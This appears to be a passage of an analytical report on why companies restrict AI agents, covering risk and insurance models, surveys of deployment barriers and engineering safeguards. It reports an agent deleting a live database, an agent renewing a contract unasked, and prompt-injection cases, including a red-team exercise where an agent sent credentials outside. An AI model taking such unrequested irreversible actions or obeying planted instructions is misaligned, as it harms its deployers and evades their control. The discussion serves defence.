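A company that could go bankrupt has reason to care about more than the average. Logarithmic utility is a common way to model this caution. It treats each doubling of wealth as equally valuable, so a loss hurts more the closer it comes to everything the company owns. For a company worth $25 million that believes an attack would cost $15 million, the last column gives the certain yearly gain it would find as attractive as each option.

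| Option | Most the company can lose in an attack | Average yearly value | Value to the cautious company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | $15 million | $350,000 | about $275,000 |
| Human approval | $50,000 | $299,500 | about $299,500 |
| Full autonomy with insurance | $1 million | $340,000 | about $340,000 |
| Better safeguard | $50,000 | $479,500 | about $479,500 |

If the better safeguard isn't available, a company that cares only about averages runs the agent at full autonomy and doesn't buy insurance. The cautious company requires approval if it can't get insurance and chooses full autonomy if it can. Its caution lowers the loss at which it starts requiring approval, from $20.05 million to about $13.9 million. Insurance can therefore change a decision even when the risk is bounded, since this company can state its possible loss in advance.

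The person who decides may also have different interests from the company. A manager who takes the blame for losses and gets no credit for savings does best by refusing the agent, even with the better safeguard, because any deployment could go wrong. A little credit may not change this. Suppose the manager receives 1% of the savings as a bonus but would lose a job worth $300,000 to them if an attack cost more than $50,000. Choosing full autonomy over approval raises the bonus by $2,000, but the added risk of losing the job costs the manager $3,000 on average. The manager therefore requires approval whether an attack would cost $100,000 or $100 million. Insurance doesn't help, because it pays the company and the manager still loses the job.

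Managers and workers worry about blame. In workshops for *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), one participant expected to be "the one who takes the fall" if an agent's advice backfired. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) discusses evidence that avoiding blame can be a powerful motive for delegating a decision, but also the argument that people may be blamed for a machine's accidents. An approval step may appeal to a manager partly because it moves some of the blame to the clerk. People can also have an incentive to approve AI, as with the decision makers who told TrendAI that they felt pressure to do so despite security concerns.

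### Attempts to price or budget an agent's risk

Researchers have proposed several ways to replace the unknown L with a number a company can use. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) start from the unbounded-risk explanation, arguing that users who can't bound a loss in advance will probably give agents only low-stakes tasks. Under their proposed standard, a third party holds the agent's fee in escrow until someone has checked the work. If the agent also handles the user's money, an underwriter can promise to repay losses in return for a premium, and may require the agent's provider to put up collateral.

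The simulation covered 5,000 transactions. When the premium equalled the expected loss that the collateral did not cover, users bought cover for 44.6% of transactions, but the underwriter became insolvent. Doubling the premium cut the share to 12.6%. These figures measure demand for cover, not for agents. Users in the simulation can also lose no more than the money they hand to the agent, so every loss has a known maximum from the start. The results therefore don't test the claim that unbounded losses make users hold back.

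Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, price each task based on the customer, the assets at stake and a record of the agent's actions. They count a deployment as viable if its benefit exceeds the sum of the expected claim, the cost of controls and administration, and an extra charge for the worst 5% of cases. In a synthetic portfolio, whether controls helped depended on the size of this extra charge, as the decision model implies. With a heavy charge, the best controls raised the share of viable deployments from 51.5% to 67.5%. With no charge, every deployment was viable without controls, and adding the same controls lowered the share to 91.6%.

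The effect was much smaller on 1,000 records of real coding agents, where the same heavy charge raised the share only from 83.6% to 83.9%. Xu and colleagues also had to assign losses by rules based on public incidents, because no collection of insurance claims for AI agents exists yet. They found that more accurate prices did not reduce extreme losses, which fell only when the system intervened before an action. They restrict their method to agents with a defined role and limited permissions. A company that wants a price for a general office assistant may therefore have to limit the assistant's role and permissions first, and would then get the ceiling only by making the assistant less useful.

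*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sets a budget for a series of actions. Before the agent makes a refund or deletes a record, the system deducts a charge for the risk, which the companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), calls a "risk toll". If too little of the budget remains, the system substitutes a safer action, such as drafting the refund for a person to approve. Chen raises the budget step by step and measures how much authority the agent gains and how much it loses, which amounts to measuring the capability-control trade-off.

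In a simulation of five customer-service cases, an unrestricted agent lost $302 on average. A fixed limit on each action allowed 75% of the agent's authority and barely reduced the loss, to $287. A budget that allowed 77% cut the loss to $147, and one that allowed 63% cut it to $52. In another test, on a database, the average loss was $227 at a budget of 6,250 units. At 6,500, the budget was large enough for the agent to delete a table, and the loss jumped to $947, about the same as with no restrictions. For some tasks, then, a company may have to choose between withholding one dangerous action and accepting nearly all of the risk. Chen's measure of authority also doesn't account for value, so the 37% withheld to cut the customer-service loss to $52 may include the agent's most profitable work.

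A limit on each agent may not keep the company's total loss to an acceptable level. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulate 50 purchasing agents that may each spend up to $50,000 on an order, at a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a supplier's price jumps, many of the agents buy at once. Every order obeys the limits, but the company's exposure reaches 2.4 times the total it was willing to risk, or 48 times with 1,000 agents. If the company in the invoice example ran 50 agents, each with a $50,000 cap, one attack on all of them could cost $2.5 million.

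A budget shared by all 50 agents kept the company within its limit in all 300 simulated runs. It let through the routine orders that came before the price jump but only 14% of the orders that followed it, so the company stayed within its limit by giving up purchases when its agents' demand was highest. Staying within the limit also depended on correct prices. When the system charged half of what it should have for each order, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs. When the price jump also made orders harder to reverse, the company exceeded its limit in 59% of runs.

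Insurers would need their own estimates. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the AIUC report, proposes calculating premiums by multiplying the severity and probability of a loss by the amount of exposure, then adjusting for safeguards, industry and the risk of simultaneous losses. Insurers would estimate probability from performance tests and the upper end of severity from red teaming, in which testers attack the system to see how much damage they can do. Red teaming can reveal that a potential loss is larger than the company thought, but it can't establish a ceiling, because a real attacker may find something the testers missed.

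### Where the explanations predict different behaviour

In the invoice example, either insurance or a better safeguard is enough for the company to stop requiring approval for every payment, so its behavior after getting both would reveal little about its reasons. The two explanations make different predictions when only the insurance or only the safeguard changes.

| Situation | If unbounded risk is the main cause | If the trade-off is the main cause |
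|---|---|---|
| A new cap on losses, with the same safeguards | Companies give agents more freedom | Little changes |
| Safeguards that cost less usefulness, with no cap on losses | Little changes | Companies give agents more freedom |
| Tasks with a small blast radius | Little hesitancy | Hesitancy wherever required safeguards remove useful work |
| Tasks with a large blast radius | Hesitancy unless someone can state a ceiling | Hesitancy only where safeguards remove useful work |

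A loss cap makes little difference if the losses are already limited. Suppose thieves take $5,000 a week from the invoice agent, and the bank's limit prevents any larger theft. The thefts total $260,000 a year, which reduces the value of full autonomy from $500,000 to $240,000, so the company prefers approval if approval stops nearly all of them. An insurance policy that covers losses above $1 million wouldn't change that decision, because it would never pay out. The decision would change if a safeguard stopped the thefts and reduced the agent's value by $20,000.

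The opposite case again involves a 1% chance of an unknown loss, but now the company could replace the clerk with an automated check. The check would stop nine attacks in ten and reduce the agent's value by $20,000, but it wouldn't limit the damage from the tenth attack. The agent would then be worth $480,000 − 0.001L on average, which is more than it would be worth with the clerk's approval unless L exceeds $180.5 million. A company that objected mainly to the lost work would switch to the automated check, while one that needed a ceiling on its losses would keep the clerk.

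Insurance is a less clean test in practice, because companies may get a loss cap and better safeguards together. Trout and colleagues want insurers to give discounts for better safeguards, as cyber insurers already do by up to 25%. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which more firms adopted AI when they could buy insurance, even though the underlying risks were the same, but language models made the firms' decisions. Companies that lose AI cover at renewal may offer a cleaner test, because their agents and safeguards can stay the same. However, managers who mainly fear blame might not react to losing cover.

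The comparison between tasks needs care, because a sensible company already matches its safeguards to the risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the best share of actions to leave unreviewed:

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

Here c is the cost of reviewing an action, h is the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed, and β measures how strongly errors spread to later actions. In the paper's example, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 78% when the harm is about a third of the review cost, and 8% when it is 80% of the review cost. When the harm exceeds the review cost, the company should review everything. These results come from a conceptual model, not data on companies. They imply that restrictions on low-risk tasks need some other cause, such as a company-wide rule that applies the same safeguards to every agent.

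Tasks where an agent could do a lot of damage help tell the two explanations apart only if their safeguards reduce the agent's usefulness by different amounts. An agent that analyses a confidential database may work just as well on a copy with the names removed, while an agent that negotiates with strangers is much less useful if it can't read their messages. If companies hesitate over the negotiating agent but not the analysing one, the loss of usefulness matters. If they hesitate equally over both, even though the copy limits the possible damage, neither explanation fits well. Wu and colleagues' survey is a reason for caution about this test, because how much freedom developers gave their agents depended little on the type of activity.

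Most surveys don't separate these cases. Trout and colleagues cite one in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over possible errors and malfunctions. A leader could give that answer because nobody could state the maximum loss, because the safeguards removed too much of the benefit, or because the system didn't work well enough.

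## What deployers name as the barrier: security, reliability, cost and unclear value

Surveys that ask leaders to choose from a list of barriers can limit the reasons they give. Security ranks first in several of these surveys, but most of the sponsors sell products for securing agents. In other surveys, the top barrier is reliability, a lack of skills or the work of integration. Official statistics suggest that many firms that don't use AI see no use for it.

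### Surveys that put security first

The highest figures come from Okta's *Survey* (2026), for which the research firm AlphaSights questioned 150 IT and security decision-makers in January. Among their security concerns about agents, 83% named data leakage and 80% named "over-privileged access", meaning that an agent can reach more than its task requires. Okta calls these the top barriers to adoption, but its ranking covers only security concerns, including prompt injection and unauthorised actions. It omits cost and reliability, so it can't show whether security matters more than either.

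Okta also found that some 69% of respondents said security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. This comes closer to showing that weak security holds agents back, but it doesn't show how long the delays were. Okta, which sells identity management, used the survey to promote Cross App Access, a protocol for approving and revoking an agent's access to other applications. It reports that the protocol would improve confidence in deploying AI at 95% of organisations, though greater confidence may not change what they deploy.

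Docker's *The State of Agentic AI Report* surveyed 805 people who buy IT or influence its purchase, about a third each from leadership, operations and application development. Docker sells tools for containers, which package a program and isolate it from the rest of the machine. When asked about barriers to scaling agents, 40% of respondents named security or compliance, 35% cost or limited resources, 33% technical complexity, 32% a lack of skilled staff, and 31% unclear business value.

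Docker describes security as the "#1 challenge" for that 40%. But the five shares add up to 171%, so respondents could name several barriers, and many of the 40% may have considered another barrier more serious. When Docker asked about building agents, 48% named the difficulty of coordinating many components, which Docker also calls the number one challenge. Both results come from the same people, and a security vendor would naturally quote the 40%.

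The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the largest of these surveys for OpenText, which sells software for managing and securing company information. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* reports the answers of 1,878 IT and IT security practitioners. When asked why their organisation would not adopt agentic AI, 43% cited a lack of proper risk and security controls, 38% complex integration, 33% poor data, 32% high costs, 28% unclear business value and 26% a lack of expertise.

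These six shares total exactly 200%, so each respondent probably chose two reasons. If everyone had chosen two at random, each reason would have received about 33%. Security controls were ten points above that level, integration was five points above and unclear value was five points below, so security had a real but modest lead. The security answer also refers to the organisation's own controls, so a company that has never written a procedure for approving agents could choose it without believing that agents are unusually dangerous.

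### How the design of a survey affects the answer

The share of companies that name security as a barrier can depend on how many answers a survey allows. Suppose every company worries most about unreliable work and second most about security. All of them will name security if they can choose two barriers, but none will if they can choose only one.

Survey answers depend just as much on the list of options. Poor reliability is not among the reasons that Security Management reports from the Ponemon survey or among Docker's five top barriers, so a respondent with an unreliable agent had to choose something else or describe the problem as complexity. ChapsVision, which sells search software and AI agents to businesses, did include reliability as an option in *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026 Report* (2026). In that survey, 43% of executives named reliability or hallucinations (false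 statements that a model presents as fact), 42% named security and privacy, and 40% named accuracy.

ChapsVision also reports that 86% named at least one of security, reliability and accuracy. Since only 42% named security, at least 44% named reliability or accuracy. That figure could be as high as 83% if few people chose both. A survey that splits poor performance into two options can therefore make security look like an equally common concern, even when more people are concerned about performance.

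A survey can also combine security and reliability in one answer option. In McKinsey's chart *Reported challenges in adopting agentic AI*, 26% of respondents chose "security, reliability, or hallucinations", behind gaps in talent (31%) and integration with existing systems (29%). The 26% figure doesn't show how many of them feared an attack.

| Survey | Leading barrier | Share naming security | Treatment of reliability |
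|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon, in Security Management | Lack of risk and security controls | 43% | Not among the reported reasons |
| Docker | Security or compliance | 40% | Not among the top five barriers |
| ChapsVision | Reliability or hallucinations | 42% | A separate option, with accuracy listed as another |
| McKinsey's chart | Gaps in talent or capability | 26%, including reliability | Combined with security |

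Respondents also tend to name the problems their job requires them to handle, such as failed security reviews for security staff and crashes for developers. Answers differ by rank too. When Ponemon asked whether organisations had tools or processes for dealing with misuse that leads to data leaks and prompt injections, 65% of top executives said yes, compared with 35% of staff and technicians. If the two groups disagree about what their organisations already have, they may disagree at least as much about what is holding back adoption.

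Companies without agents can only predict what would stop them from deploying agents, while companies with agents have already overcome whatever stopped the others. Docker's survey leaned towards adopters. It kept only people who said they could explain "agentic AI" to a colleague, and dropped those who said they could also explain "Greenfield as a Service", a term Docker had made up. About 60% of respondents' organisations already had agents in production, whereas only 38% in the Ponemon survey had fully or partly adopted agentic AI.

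Finally, companies can worry about security and still deploy agents. Docker's figures allow a rough check. In financial services, 52% called the security of tools a major challenge, compared with 45% of all respondents on a similar question. Yet 58% of financial firms had agents in production, almost the same as the 60% overall. If worry strongly reduced adoption, that gap should be wider. However, financial firms may also gain more from agents, which would hide the effect, or they may respond to worry by narrowing their deployments.

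Even sincere reasons may not predict outcomes well. TechInformed (2026) reports on a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared businesses' expectations about AI with later results. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries. The paper concerns reasons for adopting AI. Reasons for holding back may be more accurate, since a manager usually knows who vetoed a project.

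A survey could better identify why companies hold agents back by asking each company about the last agent it stopped or restricted, and what would have had to change for that agent to go ahead. EMA's survey on friction came close by asking about restricted agents, but its question already named security as the cause.

### *Measuring Agents in Production*

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), the fullest study of working agents, gives reliability a much larger role. It draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents, held between April and November 2025. Fourteen agents were in full production and six were in pilots. They did work such as processing insurance claims, answering employees' questions and diagnosing faults in computer systems. Two to five researchers took part in each interview, and at least three researchers independently classified what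 the team had said.

The same researchers ran a 47-question online survey, which they distributed mainly at events for people who build agents, through an online course and on professional networks. They received 306 valid responses, but most of their analysis covers the 86 about agents in production or a pilot. Respondents could skip any question, so individual results are often based on far fewer answers.

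These agents had little autonomy. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said that their agent carried out at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% put the limit at four. The limits were looser when the researchers included prototypes and research projects, which suggests that teams tighten them on the way to production. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set out the sequence of work in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each task but can't change the order or add tasks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated environment with strict checks on the results.

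Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately trade capability for control to keep agents reliable. IBM's developers described the same trade-off, and this is good evidence for it from outside the company. It also suggests that organisations often make the trade to prevent ordinary mistakes rather than attacks.

The study's best-known figures come from a survey question that asked respondents to rank five categories by their importance for ongoing development and deployment. "Core technical performance" came first for 38%, "compliance and user trust" for 17%, and "transparency and governance" for 3%. Only 29 people with deployed agents answered, so these percentages represent 11 people, five people and one person. Even if the sample were random, the true share behind the 38% could be anywhere from about 23% to 56%.

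The categories are a bigger problem than the sample. Core technical performance included reliability, but also response times, computing resources and the capacity to serve more users. Security against attackers fell under "system integration and validation", along with testing and connections to older systems. The other 12 people put either that category or the quality of their data and models first. Nobody could rank security by itself, so the 38% doesn't show that developers consider reliability more important than security.

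The interviews give better evidence on that point. Teams put output quality and correctness ahead of security, and generally thought their agents' design already took care of security. Six teams gave their agents read-only access, so an agent could propose a repair but an engineer had to carry it out. Three kept agents in isolated or simulated environments. One placed its own software between the agent and the live systems, and another gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it. That last team said the arrangement remained difficult because an agent could get around the restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

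These teams had already addressed security by limiting what their agents could do, so they could focus on correctness. Security still mattered, since 20 of the 29 survey respondents who described their data said that their agents retrieved confidential or sensitive information.

In five of the 20 case studies, the agent had to connect to older systems with existing security and compliance requirements, which limited its functions or narrowed its deployment. Pan and colleagues list these cases under reliability, so the study's headline doesn't show that security rules restricted these agents.

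### The projects that never reached production

Studies of deployed agents are subject to survivorship bias because they leave out projects that companies stopped before launch. Suppose 100 companies each build an invoice agent. Security reviews stop 40 of the agents, and the other 60 launch but sometimes misread amounts. A survey of the companies that launched would find that reliability is the main problem, even though security was the only barrier that had prevented deployment.

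Security is especially easy to miss in this way because companies often check it only once. The security team approves or rejects the invoice agent, and after an approval the developers move on. Reliability needs attention every day because new suppliers send invoices in new formats. A developer with a working agent will therefore tend to name reliability as the barrier, even if security concerns nearly stopped the project a year earlier.

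Projects that failed because the agents made too many mistakes are missing too, so the bias doesn't necessarily favour reliability. Researchers would need to know why projects ended to tell which way it runs. EMA's August survey provides some evidence. Security was a major factor in nearly half of the paused or cancelled pilots. The survey's sponsor sells protection for agents, but even allowing for that, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that security is a minor concern.

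Who agreed to take part may also have distorted the results. Teams accepted or declined the researchers' invitations according to company policy, and companies strict about security are probably less willing to describe their systems to outsiders. Pan and colleagues present the study as qualitative evidence of how teams work, and advise against treating its percentages as fixed estimates for the whole field.

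### Stronger models

Many of the teams in the interviews used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which were leading models in 2025. Newer models can do far more without help. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) describes agents that run for hours, days or months, and concludes that the technology is here but companies are not yet ready for it. If so, the main obstacle is now the company rather than the model. Forrester sells advice to such companies and so has an interest in that conclusion, but it drew on interviews with people who build agents and on its own surveys.

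Companies still complain about reliability. It topped ChapsVision's list in 2026, and failures in front of customers were common in VentureBeat's August survey. One reason may be that companies give better models longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, it completes about 90% of ten-step tasks without an error, but only about 37% of 100-step tasks. A model with a tenth of the error rate would complete about 90% of the 100-step tasks, so a company that switched to it and made its tasks ten times longer would see about the same failure rate as before.

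A stronger model can also make an existing product worse. Teams write their instructions, tests and surrounding software to suit one model's behaviour, and a replacement may behave differently. Pan and colleagues found that some teams kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. It may therefore take months before a model with better benchmark scores makes an invoice agent more reliable.

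If reliability were the only barrier, we would expect companies to raise their step limits and remove approvals as models improve. The ten-step figure dates from 2025 and may now be too low for agents that write software. Repeating the survey would be more informative than another ranking of concerns, especially if it recorded which limits teams had lifted or kept.

### Workflow integration and staff resistance

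People who sell agents often blame customers' workflows and employees' distrust rather than the model or its security. AI Tech Publishing's *The Real Barriers to Deploying AI Agents* summarises a report by the venture capital firm MMC, which interviewed more than 30 founders of companies that make agents and 40 corporate users. The most common problem was fitting the agent into people's work (60%), followed by employee resistance and a lack of trust (50%) and data privacy and security (also 50%). Hallucinations and other technical limits ranked lower.

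An agent can work well and still fit badly into people's routines. If an agent that pays invoices reports its payments in a separate program, clerks who work in accounting software all day may never open it and will keep checking invoices by hand. Developers can fix this by putting the report inside the accounting software, which takes engineering work but no advance in AI or security.

The ranking is fragile because the gap between 60% and 50% is only about seven people, even if all of the 70 or so participants answered. Founders also have a reason to blame their customers' processes rather than their own product, and they learn most about the customers who signed a contract. A company that rejected agents over security may never have spoken to the founders at length.

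The evidence for staff resistance is especially mixed. The Information's *What's Holding Back Agentic AI?*, an article produced with a commercial partner, reports that the publication's readers ranked workforce resistance last. McKinsey's chart also puts internal resistance last, at 16%. Managers may underestimate it, because employees who dislike an agent can ignore it without telling anyone. A founder who installs the product on site would be more likely to notice.

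The evidence for integration as a barrier is stronger. It was the leading problem for MMC's participants and came second in both the Ponemon survey and McKinsey's chart. It is partly separate from security and partly the same problem, because each new connection also increases the damage an agent could do. In Docker's survey, more than a third of respondents said that integration created security or compliance risks. A manager who answers "integration" may therefore mean the cost of the programming or the months the security team spent reviewing the connections.

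MMC's report also groups agents by accuracy and autonomy, and its examples show that companies can tolerate poor reliability. An agent that labels marketing emails may be worth running unsupervised even if 30% of its labels are wrong, because a wrong label does almost no harm. In healthcare, an agent may draft reports with high accuracy and still need an expert to review every step, because a wrong report can harm a patient. Whether an error rate is a barrier thus depends on how much harm one error can do, which is also the central question in the unbounded-risk explanation.

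### Cost, unclear value and Gartner's forecast

In June 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. It did not break the forecast down by cause. Its analyst Anushree Verma thought that most projects were early experiments driven by hype, and that the models of the time were not mature enough to pursue complex business goals on their own. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies that claimed to sell agents had real ones, and that many others had renamed a chatbot or an older automation product.

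The announcement included a poll of 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar in January 2025 about how much their organisations had invested. Of these, 19% reported significant investments, 42% reported conservative ones, and 31% were waiting or unsure. The poll did not cover cancellations, so it does not support the 40% figure, which is the judgement of Gartner's analysts.

Gartner's forecast still has a year to run, so it can't be judged yet. In the closest comparison available, EMA found that about 30% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely or cancelled by August 2026. This makes 40% plausible, but EMA counted pilots at large companies, while Gartner's forecast covers all agentic AI projects. If companies cancel many projects because they had bought a renamed chatbot, those cancellations will also be weak evidence of hesitancy over real agents.

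Deloitte cites Gartner as predicting that more than 40% of projects will fail because older systems can't support them. Gartner's announcement mentions that older systems are difficult to integrate, but doesn't list them among its three causes. Someone who read only Deloitte's version would conclude that the remedy is new infrastructure, and would see no mention of risk controls.

In May 2026, Gartner published a separate forecast, easily confused with the original, that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident (Gartner, 2026). This forecast counts enterprises rather than projects, so an enterprise that runs 100 agents and takes away one agent's autonomy would count in full. Demoting an agent narrows what it can do on its own but keeps it in use, so the forecast could come true even if no company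 abandoned agents.

According to the May announcement, companies are wrong to apply the same controls to every agent. An agent that only summarises documents then goes through the same lengthy review as one that changes records, which delays its delivery and encourages staff to build their own tools in secret, while the agent that changes records gets too little supervision. The review makes the document agent less useful without being justified by its risk, and fixing that requires a more sensible policy rather than better technology.

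Companies' disappointment with AI is easier to document than their cancellations. IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026) reports a Gartner survey of 2,002 chief information officers and technology executives from May to July 2026. Only 13% said AI had brought their enterprise significant or transformational value, and 51% expected it to raise their total technology costs. An agent's cost is also hard to predict because it depends on how much work the model does each time it runs. ITPro's *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’* reports other Gartner research, which found that only 3% of organisations had achieved the cost savings they wanted and more than a third of AI projects had gone over budget.

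But 85% in that research still planned to spend more in the coming year, so poor returns evidently don't make most companies stop. Only 31% of the technology executives had guidelines for stopping a pilot, and 17% for abandoning a low-value project already in production. However, both surveys cover AI in general, and a company can increase its total budget while dropping its least successful agents.

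Cost seems to matter little to teams with working agents. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said the cost of running a model was negligible compared with the wages of the nurses or engineers whose time it saved. But teams whose agents cost more than they saved would probably have shut them down, so they are again likely to be missing from the sample.

Unlike reliability or cost, unclear value can explain low use without explaining hesitancy, because a company hesitates only when it expects some benefit. When it does expect a benefit, doubt about the amount can still decide whether it deploys the agent. The invoice agent was worth about $300,000 a year with human approval. If integration costs $200,000 a year, the company comes out $100,000 ahead. If the savings are half as large, it loses $50,000, and a company that insists on approval will refuse the agent. Its managers could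 then correctly blame either the security team's approval requirement or the disappointing savings.

### Official statistics on firms that do not use AI

Government surveys include companies that vendors rarely reach, but they cover AI in general rather than agents. The US Census Bureau added detailed questions on AI to its regular business survey from November 2025 to February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10% of those contacted. About 18% of firms used AI. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the share to 32%, according to the paper's abstract, because large firms in fields such as finance and information use AI more.

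The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* finds the state very close to the national average on the main measures of AI use. About 56% of its businesses did not plan to use AI in the next six months, and the Census Bureau asked them why. In the department's slides, 63% said that AI was not applicable to their business. Concerns about privacy or security were cited by 22%, and the same share cited a lack of knowledge. Fewer cited immature technology (13%), expense (7%) or a lack of skilled staff (6%).

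Privacy and security ranked well behind irrelevance but far ahead of cost. The 22% is equivalent to about 12% of all the state's businesses. That is a substantial number of firms, but some of them also gave other reasons, and a hairdresser's worry about clients' privacy is different from a worry about giving an agent access to a bank account.

European figures seem to contradict this. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), gives 2025 data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. About 70% of firms cited a lack of expertise as a reason for not using AI, 54% cited unclear legal consequences, and 53% cited concerns about data protection and privacy. Only 18% said that AI would not be useful.

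The results don't contradict each other because the surveys covered different groups. The Census Bureau asked every business without plans to use AI, including those that had never thought about it. Eurostat's percentages cover only firms that had considered AI, which BCCI notes were just 11.1% of EU enterprises with at least ten workers, so the 53% who cited data protection represent about 6% of all such enterprises. These firms were also worried about breaching data protection rules, which a company can do without being attacked, for instance by sending customers' records to a model provider without permission.

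Other official and academic research has similar findings. The British government's *AI Adoption Research* finds that the most common barriers are the lack of an identified need and limited skills. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a study in several countries in which firms that used little or no AI most often cited a lack of skills, followed by data privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems. Smaller firms were more likely to see AI as irrelevant.

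These statistics are strong evidence that security is not the only obstacle to AI across the economy. They are still consistent with security mattering more as a company gets closer to deployment, since a firm only has to address whether an agent might leak its files once it has found a use for AI and hired the staff. Because the surveys cover different countries, technologies and kinds of respondent, they can't establish this pattern, and Docker reports that security was the top barrier at every stage of adoption. Surveys that followed the same companies from their first interest to a working agent could settle the question.

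### How far reliability and security can be separated

Even a company that knows exactly why it restricted an agent may be unable to assign the reason to either security or reliability, because one restriction can address both. Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting a database, whether by mistake or on an attacker's orders. A payment limit and a clerk's approval also guard against both mistakes and attacks. The teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews said they released agents to their own employees first to reduce both reliability and security risks.

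A good record in testing can justify confidence that an agent makes few errors, but it reveals little about attacks. Suppose an agent that processes invoices misreads one amount in 1,000. In a year with 10,000 invoices it will make about ten mistakes, some too high and some too low, and most of them small. The company can estimate this rate by testing the agent on old invoices. But an attacker who learns what causes the misreading can put it into every invoice, choose the amount and ask for payment to a new account. Testing on the old invoices would not have revealed this risk, because nobody had designed them to deceive the agent.

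Some safeguards work against errors or attacks, but not both. Having the agent read each amount twice catches some random errors, but an invoice designed to mislead it will probably do so both times. Accepting invoices only from senders the company has verified blocks text planted by strangers but doesn't prevent misread amounts. A company that removes an approval step after adding the second reading was probably worried about errors, while one that removes it after starting to verify senders was probably worried about attacks.

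Researchers could also compare two agents with the same tools and error rate, one that reads only messages from staff and one that reads email from anyone. Tighter limits on the second agent would suggest that companies restrict agents because of security, while equal limits would suggest reliability. Pan and colleagues found especially restricted workflows in agents that serve people outside the company, but those agents both read text from strangers and make their mistakes in front of customers, so either concern could explain the finding.

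Poor reliability competes with weak security as an explanation for why companies hold back agents, but it is compatible with both unbounded risk and the capability-control trade-off. The Replit agent deleted a live database with no attacker involved, and the IBM developer with the fixed workflow gave up usefulness for repeatable results. If a company can't limit the damage from an error, or can prevent errors only by making the agent less useful, it has the same reasons to hesitate as a company that fears an attack. It would then keep many of its restrictions even if prompt injection were completely solved.

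## Technical guarantees: limiting the loss without losing the usefulness

Better engineering might let companies lift some of these restrictions. Engineers can make a harmful action less likely, impossible, or reversible. Only the last two limit how much a company can lose, because an unlikely action can still do unlimited damage.

### Lowering the odds and capping the loss

An attack is less likely to succeed if the model is trained to ignore planted instructions, a filter scans incoming text, or a second model reviews the agent's actions. But if such a defence stops 99 of 100 attacks on the invoice agent, the one that succeeds can still take as much money as before.

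Permissions, isolation and rules enforced outside the model can cap the loss. If the bank's software blocks payments to accounts that aren't on file, the agent can't pay a thief's account, even if the thief has completely fooled the model. A 24-hour hold on payments, as in the earlier example, leaves time to reverse a mistake.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions, one of which was to send login credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences inside the model check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but these instructions came from the user. Blocking unapproved network destinations would have stopped the leak no matter who gave the instructions.

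### Authority for a single task

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security chiefs, describes an invoice agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount are permitted, so a spending limit wouldn't stop the payment. But the renewal would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

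OpenAI's approach is to give an agent authority for one task at a time. When an employee asks the agent to pay the day's approved invoices, the company's systems issue a digital pass that records who made the request, which agent is acting and for what purpose. The agent's software exchanges this pass for narrower ones, each valid for a short time and for one kind of action on one system. The payment system itself checks the pass before releasing money. To do anything outside the task, such as renewing a subscription, the agent needs a new pass or approval from someone it can't influence.

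The guide also defines a "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing an agent can do before somebody else has to make a decision. Suppose the day's approved invoices total $80,000 and the agent's passes cover nothing else. The company can then state $80,000 as the ceiling on stolen payments for that task. The ceiling doesn't cover leaks. OpenAI points out that if an agent has already read a confidential file, approving its outgoing message doesn't undo that.

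OpenAI gives no figures for attacks prevented or work lost. The loss of usefulness should depend on how often an agent needs something outside its task. That will be rare for an agent that pays approved invoices and common for a general office assistant. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar describes a stricter version in which a separate program holds the passwords and makes every call, and the agent can only choose from a fixed list of tools. He notes that such an agent can't improvise and that someone has to write a new tool definition for every service it needs.

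### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

Even if an agent has only the access its task requires, an attacker can misuse that access by planting text for the agent to read. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, addresses this by keeping outside text away from the model that decides what to do.

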